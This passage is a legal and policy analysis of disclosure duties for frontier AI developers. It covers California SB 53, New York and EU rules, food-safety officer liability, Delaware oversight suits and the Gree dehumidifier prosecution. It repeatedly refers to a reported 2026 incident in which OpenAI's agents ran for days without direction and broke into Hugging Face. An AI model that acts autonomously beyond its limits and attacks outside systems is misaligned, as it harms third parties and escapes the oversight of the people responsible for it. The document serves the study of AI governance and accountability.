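Some evidence in the system card, however, suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex can work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI itself wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model still produced new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a whole attack alone, and its failure on Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggests that it could not.

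The weakest part of the defence is that OpenAI used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" to the contrary. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

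The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents worked for days without direction. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the model behind it clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). The models involved were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour in July does not show what that model could do in February. But it weakens any claim that OpenAI could still wait for better evidence before protecting itself against its own models.

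### What a developer must publish under SB 53

The Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include defining capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators and managing the risk from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change.

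The Act sets no capability thresholds of its own. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. OpenAI wrote its 2025 thresholds for much greater harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law while remaining below OpenAI's thresholds.

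No provision of SB 53 requires a developer to announce that a model has crossed a threshold, but two may reveal it. Under one of them, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A developer releases a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or testing. OpenAI would have had to publish this summary for GPT-6 Astra only at the rollout, weeks after it voluntarily announced that the model might have crossed a threshold.

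Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. If a model crossed a threshold the day after one summary, the state might not learn of it for three months. A developer that had made no assessment would have nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

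A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it has removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This preserves the original for a later investigation, but the Act does not authorise any official to test a model or inspect a developer's records on site.

### Incidents, false statements and whistleblowers

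A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act does not specify what happens if a developer should have discovered an incident sooner. A company in OpenAI's position in June 2026, with staff who saw the signs and misunderstood them, could argue that its 15 days had not begun.

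SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that publicly denied a known crossing would probably violate this rule, but a company that said nothing might not, unless its silence made another statement misleading or left a required report incomplete.

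SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed that its framework did not require the extra safeguards, the exception would protect its statement that it was complying.

But the exception covers only statements. The Act separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that clause contains no state-of-mind requirement. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could face a penalty for omitting the safeguards even if it had believed in good faith that they did not apply. The court might still impose a smaller penalty because of that good faith, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. This assumes that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had to follow under SB 53. OpenAI's reported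 defence concerned what the document meant.

Employees may be the state's best source of information about an undisclosed threshold crossing. The Act protects staff whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation.

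In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an evaluator who thought the model was more autonomous than the company claimed could use these rules to report a suspected breach of the framework, even if no one had been hurt. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place.

### Who pays

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million during drafting. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

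No provision of SB 53 makes an executive personally liable. The Act defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, which can legally mean a company or an individual. An OpenAI executive would not ordinarily fit that definition, and would certainly not meet the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Officers and directors must receive the anonymous staff reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except reports that accuse them. The reports could help prove what an executive knew, but SB 53 does not penalize an executive for knowing it.

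California's Unfair Competition Law might also make an executive indirectly liable. It allows the state to penalise any person who engages in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeal court applied it to a company president who had taken part in the company's unlawful practices. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a prosecutor could argue that an executive who directed a breach of SB 53 had engaged in an unlawful practice. This argument is plausible but untested for AI, and the penalty would probably be small.

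### What the Attorney General did

In February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026.

Bonta acted on the Hugging Face break-in instead. He announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena covering wider cybersecurity risks at OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When he sued in November, he said the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

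The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds for the suit. However, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 addresses.

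Bonta may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework, and he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. Under the older laws, he also does not have to prove what an ambiguous table meant.

He named two OpenAI entities and no executive. The complaint also lists "Does 1-100", California's usual placeholder for defendants a plaintiff may identify later, so he could try to add individuals. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June in a separate suit over ChatGPT, lists Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities.

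### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have written similar duties into law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose AI, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to follow them.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Personal liability for executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
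| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger to people | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None |
| California SB 53 | Release of a new model | The public | At or before release | $1 million per violation | None |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation | None |
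| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 52 and 101 | Model meets the test for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | European Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
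| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, or launch of a model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on type; by launch for the model report | None of its own; the Commission can fine breaches of the Act | None |

Illinois has passed SB 315. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists it with New York's law among those that SB 53 inspired. SB 315 shares California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a model crossing a threshold without doing anything harmful would not count as one in Illinois either.

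Article 52 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to disclose a crossing. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and the developer plans no launch. The Act presumes systemic risk from the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance, so the duty is easy to enforce. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, since two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in their ability to hack or to help make a weapon. Article 52 also requires only one notice that a model has systemic risk, so the developer need not notify the Commission again when the model later reaches High or Critical on the developer's own scale.

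Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each such model, including its risk assessment, by the time the model goes on the market. The report would normally reveal that the model had crossed a threshold, though perhaps long after the developer first knew.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company for negligence as well as intent. The Commission could fine a developer that carelessly failed to realize it had a duty to notify, or one that gave the Commission misleading information. The fines fall on the company that provides the model, and the Act does not create a separate penalty for its executives.

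### When silence pays

A simple calculation suggests how much the size of the penalty matters. Let G be what a company gains by staying silent about a crossing, p the probability that the authorities detect and prove it, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about the expected financial result will stay silent when

G > p × F

Suppose a company can avoid a delay that would cost it $50 million by staying silent, and has a 0.3 chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed about $167 million ($50 million divided by 0.3) to make silence unprofitable. California's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of only $300,000. Even if detection were certain, that penalty would not deter a company that stood to gain more than $1 million.

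These sums are small for a leading developer. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, and at that rate a company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. It would earn $50 million in a little over nine hours, so that is not an extravagant estimate of the gain from silence. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.4 billion on a full year of that revenue. At the same chance of detection, the expected cost of silence would be about $420 million, more than eight times the assumed gain. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and nobody knows the true values of G and p.

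Repeated violations could raise the total penalty in California, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. If OpenAI violated its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex and unreasonably claimed to have followed it, a court might find two violations, with penalties of up to $2 million in total. Nolan reported that penalties might depend on how long a breach lasted, but the Act mentions only severity and does not provide for a separate penalty each day. For the total to reach $167 million, the state would need to prove 167 violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

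The formula also leaves out the consequences a company may fear most, such as lost customers, departing staff, private lawsuits and suits under other state laws. These may explain why OpenAI disclosed the High classification in February even though the possible penalty under SB 53 was so small. The value of p can also change, since whistleblower protection raises it and a company can lower it by keeping fewer records or telling fewer people. Finally, the formula assumes that someone weighs the gains and losses and decides to stay silent, which does not describe the staff who misread the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

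It also does not distinguish the company from the people who run it. An executive who owns shares or expects a bonus may gain personally from an early launch, while the company pays any fine. For that executive, F is zero under SB 53, apart from the fine's effect on the share price.

### Why vague thresholds are safer for a developer

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but lets the developer write it, so a developer that only wanted to avoid penalties would make its promises vague. Suppose one company promises to complete five named safeguards before more than a hundred employees use a High model, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards before "large-scale" use. An investigator could check the first promise in an afternoon but might argue for years about whether the second had been kept.

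OpenAI's framework has already caused this problem twice. The ambiguity over autonomy gave the company a defence in February. In July, several experts told Fortune that the models that attacked Hugging Face appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported them. But he acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because it might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the definition.

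Developers still have reasons to write detailed frameworks. Detail helps them win customers and reassure their own staff, and those that have signed the EU's Code must define measurable risk tiers. The duty to publish and justify changes also makes it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed. But SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a change and does not require publication before the release of the model that prompted it. Johnston called the law's floor low, describing it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

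A legislature could respond by requiring minimum content in every framework, and the GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests what to require. OpenAI had three tests of hacking ability with cut-offs, and when the model passed them, the company applied the High classification without a public fight. The dispute arose over long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no robust test or cut-off. A useful rule would require a developer to attach a test to every condition in its framework, state which result triggers each safeguard, and say what it will do if the result is unclear. If the default had been to apply the safeguard whenever the developer could not rule out the ability, OpenAI would have had much less room to argue.

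There are good reasons not to require too much detail in frameworks. Singer and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and they treat the level of detail as a choice California has yet to make. A useful cut-off may become useless within a year. Numerical cut-offs also leave room for judgement, as OpenAI showed when it decided how to count Astra's refusals in its biology tests. And if developers choose their own cut-offs, some may set them so high that no model will reach them soon. Preventing that would require a regulator with the expertise and power to reject a framework, and SB 53 provides neither.

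A requirement to state tests and defaults still seems worthwhile, because it leaves scientific judgments to the developer while making its promises easier to check. Legislators could also borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. That rule would probably have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in the Midas Project's favour. On its own, it might encourage companies to promise less, so it would work best alongside a list of promises that every framework must include.

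## Food safety: officers and directors who should have prevented the danger

SB 53 penalizes only the company, while American food law can also punish individual officers. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict a senior officer because the company sold or stored contaminated food, even if the officer took no part and did not know. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, has a separate civil rule that lets shareholders sue directors and officers who made no honest effort to monitor a serious risk. Both rules are relevant to the problem before the Hugging Face break-in, when warnings stopped with junior staff instead of reaching the people who could have acted on them.

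### How an officer can be guilty without knowing

The doctrine began with a case against the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. The government charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeal court overturned his conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company. The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four.

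In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through individuals. If the law could reach only the company, a fine would become what a congressional committee had called "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". He accepted that convicting someone unaware of any wrongdoing could be harsh, but Congress had chosen to place the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on the public, who could not. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act therefore reached a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Frankfurter declined to define which employees stood in that relation and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

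The Supreme Court returned to the question in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found rodents there too. The agency wrote again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but they found more food contaminated by rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

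The government's case against an officer like Park has three parts:

1. The company violated the Act.
2. The officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly.
3. He failed to do so.

The government does not have to prove that the officer knew about the violation or that anyone fell ill. Acme's offence was holding food in a building where rodents could get at it. But a job title alone is not enough to convict, and the trial judge told the jury that being chief executive did not by itself make Park guilty.

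Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, based the rule on the duty Congress had imposed. Officers must look for violations and correct them, but their main duty is to set up measures that prevent violations. An officer who neglects that duty may well not know what is going on in the warehouse, so requiring proof of knowledge would excuse the people the duty is aimed at. A federal appeal court had given a more practical reason in a 1943 case about bad eggs. It thought that having to prove guilty knowledge would make the law difficult or impossible to enforce.

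An officer can argue in his defence that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, because the Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible". He must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park did not ask for a jury instruction on this defence. The Supreme Court remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. The Philadelphia letter also damaged Park's argument that he had relied on good people. Mostly the same people ran sanitation in both cities, so from 1970 he had reason to know that delegating to them was not working.

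### The egg company and the first serious test of prison

For decades, the punishments in the leading cases were small. Dotterweich paid $500 on each count and served 60 days' probation, and Park paid $250 in all. Then, in 2015, a federal judge in Iowa sentenced Jack DeCoster, who owned the egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, to three months in prison and a fine of $100,000 each. Quality Egg had to pay $6.8 million, according to AVMA's *Egg executives exhaust appeals over prison sentences* (2017).

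Contaminated eggs gave some 56,000 people in the United States salmonella in 2010, by the estimate of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), Judge Diana Murphy wrote that some tests of the company's hens and barns had come back positive since 2006, with increasing frequency, but that it tested its eggs only once before July 2010. It had hired the consultants who had rid the family's farms in Maine of salmonella, but did not fully follow their advice in Iowa. Inspectors later found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew it was selling contaminated eggs.

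The Quality Egg case is closer to an AI company's position than Park's warehouse is. A positive barn test did not prove that any egg was contaminated, but it was a reason to test the eggs. A score above one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds has much the same status. No regulation required Quality Egg to test its eggs after a positive barn test until the federal egg-safety rule took effect in July 2010, but Murphy still held it against the DeCosters that the company had not done so.

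The DeCosters argued that constitutional due process forbade any prison sentence for an offence they had not known about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* records that business groups supported them, distinguishing prison from the fines the Supreme Court had allowed. Murphy rejected the argument. In her view, the two men were liable for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. She held that a law protecting public welfare can omit a knowledge requirement if the penalty is "relatively small", the conviction does not seriously damage the defendant's reputation, and Congress intended the result. Her court had already treated a maximum of one year as relatively small. She contrasted this with another appeal court's ruling that a felony conviction with a two-year maximum was too severe.

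The three judges split three ways. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed to uphold the sentences only because the DeCosters had been negligent, and he read *Park* as requiring negligence in every such case. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, would not have allowed prison without a guilty mind, and he pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. So two of the three had serious doubts about imprisoning an officer who was not personally at fault, and even Murphy concluded that the DeCosters were negligent. According to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, three judges of the full court voted to rehear the case, too few to grant a rehearing. The Supreme Court declined to take it in May 2017, and Thomas (2017), in *The Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Park Doctrine Case*, called the decision left standing "fractured". The safest reading is that an officer who carelessly failed to prevent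 a danger can go to prison for a few months, but it is still unsettled whether a careful officer can.

### Suing directors in Delaware

Delaware's rule is civil, and the public cannot use it. Directors owe duties to their company, and if they breach them, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf. The duty to oversee the company's risks is named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting a serious risk to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, including any "red flags" it raises.

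In either case the shareholder must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness, even gross negligence, is not enough. Delaware companies can, and commonly do, excuse directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but they cannot excuse bad faith. The judge who decided *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

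For more than twenty years, shareholders rarely succeeded with claims that directors had failed to oversee a company's risks. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, which had to recall all its products. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results, although managers had received several. The directors replied that the company followed FDA rules and had regular inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have the board itself monitor a risk so central to the business, and that managers' routine compliance with regulations did not meet that duty.

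The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. CaseBriefsCo's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains that new flight software relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the planes' noses down, and that Boeing had not sufficiently explained the software to pilots and regulators. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The court allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead, and they settled for $237.5 million.

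The directors' insurers paid that money to Boeing, and the victims' families received none of it. The changes to Boeing's governance may have mattered more. Boeing agreed to set up a board committee on aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, in a case about how the former head of human resources at McDonald's handled sexual harassment. It held that an officer must watch for red flags within his or her own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and report them upward.

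### The limits of the Delaware duty

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the panel's bolts for a repair and had not put them back or recorded the removal, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Shareholders sued 25 directors and officers, quoting 95 pages of internal safety reports as evidence that the board had ignored dozens of red flags.

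Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. In her view, the reports showed directors doing what *Caremark* requires and contained no warning of continuing violations of law or of an impending disaster. The claims against thirteen officers also failed, because a shareholder can sue on a company's behalf only if the board could not decide impartially whether to sue, and this board could. Debevoise infers in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) that a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and relate closely to the harm that followed, and that the defendants must have consciously ignored it.

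A board can therefore protect itself by asking for information. This is a good incentive, but it may lead boards to collect reports mainly for protection. The lawyers for Boeing's directors made the related point that red flags lose their meaning if everything counts as one. A board that receives a hundred pages on model evaluations every quarter could easily miss the one result that matters.

Boards with no oversight system are most at risk. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) contrasts two cases. The directors of the software company SolarWinds escaped a claim over a cyberattack because they had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, even though the committees never reported back to the full board. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), a claim survived against a drug company's directors who had no committee for FDA compliance and no process for seeing the agency's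 warning letters.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. In November a shareholder sued Alphabet's board in a federal court in California, alleging that it had ignored red flags about AI. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, describes a dispute over copyright and biometric data and does not mention dangerous capabilities.

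### A chief executive whose staff did not report a crossing

Suppose a developer's evaluation team finds that a new model has passed every cut-off for a High level of cyber ability. The team's manager thinks the tests are unreliable and files the result without telling anyone senior. A month later the company releases the model with a risk summary that omits the result, and the chief executive learns of the result from a journalist.

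Prosecutors could not use *Park* against her, because that case interpreted the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which does not cover AI models. The company may have broken SB 53 by publishing an incomplete summary, but SB 53 creates no crime and penalises only the company. Courts have applied California's Unfair Competition Law to a company president who took part in unlawful practices, but she took no part. Laws that punish a knowing failure to report, such as those for dangerous products, would not cover her either. Punishing an officer like her would therefore require a new statute. It would have to oblige the company to report a crossing, and make it an offence for an officer with the authority to ensure the report is made to fail to do so. It would be wise to include a sentence stating expressly that officers are liable, because Justice Frank Murphy objected in his *Dotterweich* dissent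 that Congress had never clearly said it meant to punish them.

With such a law, the prosecution would be fairly simple. In a company like OpenAI, the framework gives the chief executive the final decision on thresholds, so her authority would hardly be in doubt. She could not defend herself by saying that nobody told her, because she could have required staff to send her every result above a cut-off.

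A Delaware claim needs no new law, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. A court would probably regard dangerous capabilities as central to a frontier developer's business, much as food safety was to Blue Bell's. It is less certain that a court would treat them as a matter of legal compliance. Zurn distinguishes legal duties, which directors may not choose to break, from business risks, which they may weigh as they see fit. SB 53 helps shareholders here because it legally requires a developer to follow its own framework. Bad faith is harder to show, and one manager's mistake inside a working system falls far short of it.

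Slightly different facts would change the outcome under both rules. The table gives the likely result for the chief executive in each case.

| What went wrong | A new offence modelled on *Park* | Delaware oversight claim under present law |
|---|---|---|
| The company had no procedure for sending test results to senior management | Guilty | Possible, if she knowingly neglected to create one |
| A procedure existed, but a manager misjudged the result | Guilty if the offence is strict; if it requires negligence, it depends on how good the procedure was | Very likely to fail |
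| Staff falsified the result | Good grounds for the powerlessness defence | Very likely to fail |
| She already knew that results were getting lost, and did nothing | Guilty, with the earlier warning as strong evidence | Her greatest exposure |

The last row resembles Park's position after the Philadelphia letter. OpenAI's leaders are arguably in that position now, since their own account of the Hugging Face break-in records that people higher up did not understand the June alert. If a similar alert were missed in 2027, they could hardly claim they had no reason to doubt the system.

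The manager who filed the result away is probably too junior to owe a Delaware oversight duty. If the head of safety had seen the result and deliberately kept it from the chief executive, the McDonald's ruling would support a claim against him. But the board would normally decide whether to bring the claim.

Even a successful Delaware claim would do little about nondisclosure itself. Damages compensate the company for its losses, so if the only loss was a $1 million penalty under SB 53, there would be little to recover. Some of a developer's shareholders are its own staff and investors, who may have profited from the early release. Companies can also reincorporate outside Delaware, and Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been urging them to do so because Delaware is supposedly too hard on directors. One advantage of Delaware law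 is that shareholders can demand internal records before they sue, as Boeing's did, and those records might reveal a threshold crossing that the company had never disclosed.

### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

Justice Murphy called it a fundamental principle that "guilt is personal". Dotterweich had not known about the drugs or helped ship them, so Murphy thought the company could hold him responsible for mismanagement but the state should not convict him of a crime. This objection is even stronger for AI, because experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a threshold, while anyone who looks can see a rat in a warehouse.

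Defenders of the doctrine usually answer that the penalties are modest. That answer is good for Park's $250 fine, weaker for three months in prison, and would fail for the penalties some people would want for AI. Slabe, who wants AI companies to face criminal liability, accepts that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to offences with modest penalties. A felony carrying several years in prison would need to require proof of knowledge or intent to survive in court and to be fair.

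Modest penalties may also fail to deter wealthy executives. Judge Murphy upheld the DeCosters' prison sentences partly because a misdemeanour conviction does not gravely damage a reputation. But a $100,000 fine means almost nothing to an executive whose shares are worth hundreds of millions, so if the conviction carries no stigma either, only the prison term is likely to deter her. A legislature might therefore want to raise the maximum penalty, but it could then no longer use the modest penalties to justify convicting executives who did not know of the violation.

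The powerlessness defence is more durable, but its value depends on how a legislature words the offence. If the crime were failing to disclose that a model had crossed a threshold, many executives could honestly say they had no way of knowing, because even a low test score does not rule out a crossing, and trials would turn into arguments between experts. A legislature could instead make it a crime not to report a result above a declared cut-off within a fixed number of days. Executives would then plainly have had the power to comply, and the defence would protect only those whose staff had deceived them or who had been overruled.

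An officer can defend herself under *Park* by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation. But on a strict reading, she could still be guilty after taking every reasonable precaution if some further step within her power would have prevented it. That might be tolerable if the punishment is a small fine. Before anyone goes to prison, the law should require at least negligence, as Gruender thought it already did, or allow a defence of reasonable care. Slabe would give companies that defence in his proposed offence of failing to prevent harm.

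The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already grades its offences by intent. The DeCosters committed a misdemeanour that required no knowledge of the violation, while Quality Egg, which sold eggs with false dates, committed a felony that required intent to defraud or mislead. An AI law could do the same, with a short maximum sentence for an executive who carelessly failed to ensure that test results reached her, and a much longer one for an executive who hid them. The lesser offence would be worth having even if prosecutors seldom used it, because it would give executives a reason to ask about bad test results.

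It would be harder to enforce than food law. FDA inspectors found the rodents in Baltimore, and an FDA letter had put Park on notice in 1970. Without a comparable right to inspect frontier developers, a prosecutor would usually have to rely on whistleblowers or the company's own records.

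## Product and nuclear hazards: individuals punished for not reporting

In 2025 two American executives, Charley Loh and Simon Chu, went to prison for not promptly telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, that dehumidifiers they sold could catch fire. The evidence against them was largely their own emails and a meeting that the participants had agreed to record. Loh and Chu knew a great deal about the hazard, whereas food law can punish an officer who knew nothing. Their case is therefore the closest precedent for executives who know that a model has crossed a capability threshold and stay silent.

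American law has imposed similar reporting duties on the nuclear and chemical industries since the 1970s, in nearly identical wording, but individuals have rarely been punished for breaking them.

### What Loh and Chu knew

Loh was chief executive and Chu chief administrative officer of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from its Chinese parent, Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai. They and Loh's brother, the finance chief, effectively controlled Gree USA. The best account of when events happened is Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), which the Gree companies agreed on with prosecutors. Loh and Chu were not parties to it.

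On 26 July 2012 Loh saw a video of a burning dehumidifier. He forwarded it to a manager at Gree's Hong Kong subsidiary, marked it "urgent" and noted that it was the third report since June of a Gree appliance catching fire. By 4 September he had tested units from his own warehouse, found that they burned, and told the manager that he planned to inform the CPSC. The manager replied that the parent company would "fully indemnify Gree USA for any expense and responsibility". On 10 September Loh wrote to the parent company's chairperson that headquarters had told him not to report. He warned her that people who withheld such information could face prosecution, but nobody replied.

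At the recorded meeting on 19 September, the Hong Kong manager described two defects. The compressors could overheat, and the plastic around them did not meet the fire-resistance standard set by UL, a product-testing organisation. He wanted to delay a recall for six to nine months to protect sales, and argued that cooler weather would prevent fires in the meantime. When Loh suggested an outside test, the manager urged the Americans not to commission one, because it would show that the plastic failed the standard.

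Loh wrote twice more that month that he would report the defects, but he did not. In November an independent laboratory confirmed the overheating, and a lawyer advised him to tell the CPSC immediately. In January the company's insurer suggested the same. Gree USA kept selling dehumidifiers in each of those months. Its first report, on 14 March 2013, mentioned neither defect. A fuller report in April claimed that the companies had not concluded that the product was a substantial hazard.

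The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) adds that Loh and Chu received more than $6 million in bonuses after sales stopped in June 2013. The memorandum argues for a long sentence and calls Loh "the engine on which the entire scheme ran". In the companies' account, which is more favorable to him, he argued for a report four times in writing. But he never sent his warnings to the CPSC. An officer with a legal duty to inform a regulator does not meet it by objecting to his superiors. Under such a law, a head of safety at an AI company who was overruled about a threshold would still have to inform the regulator.

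### The duty and the sentences

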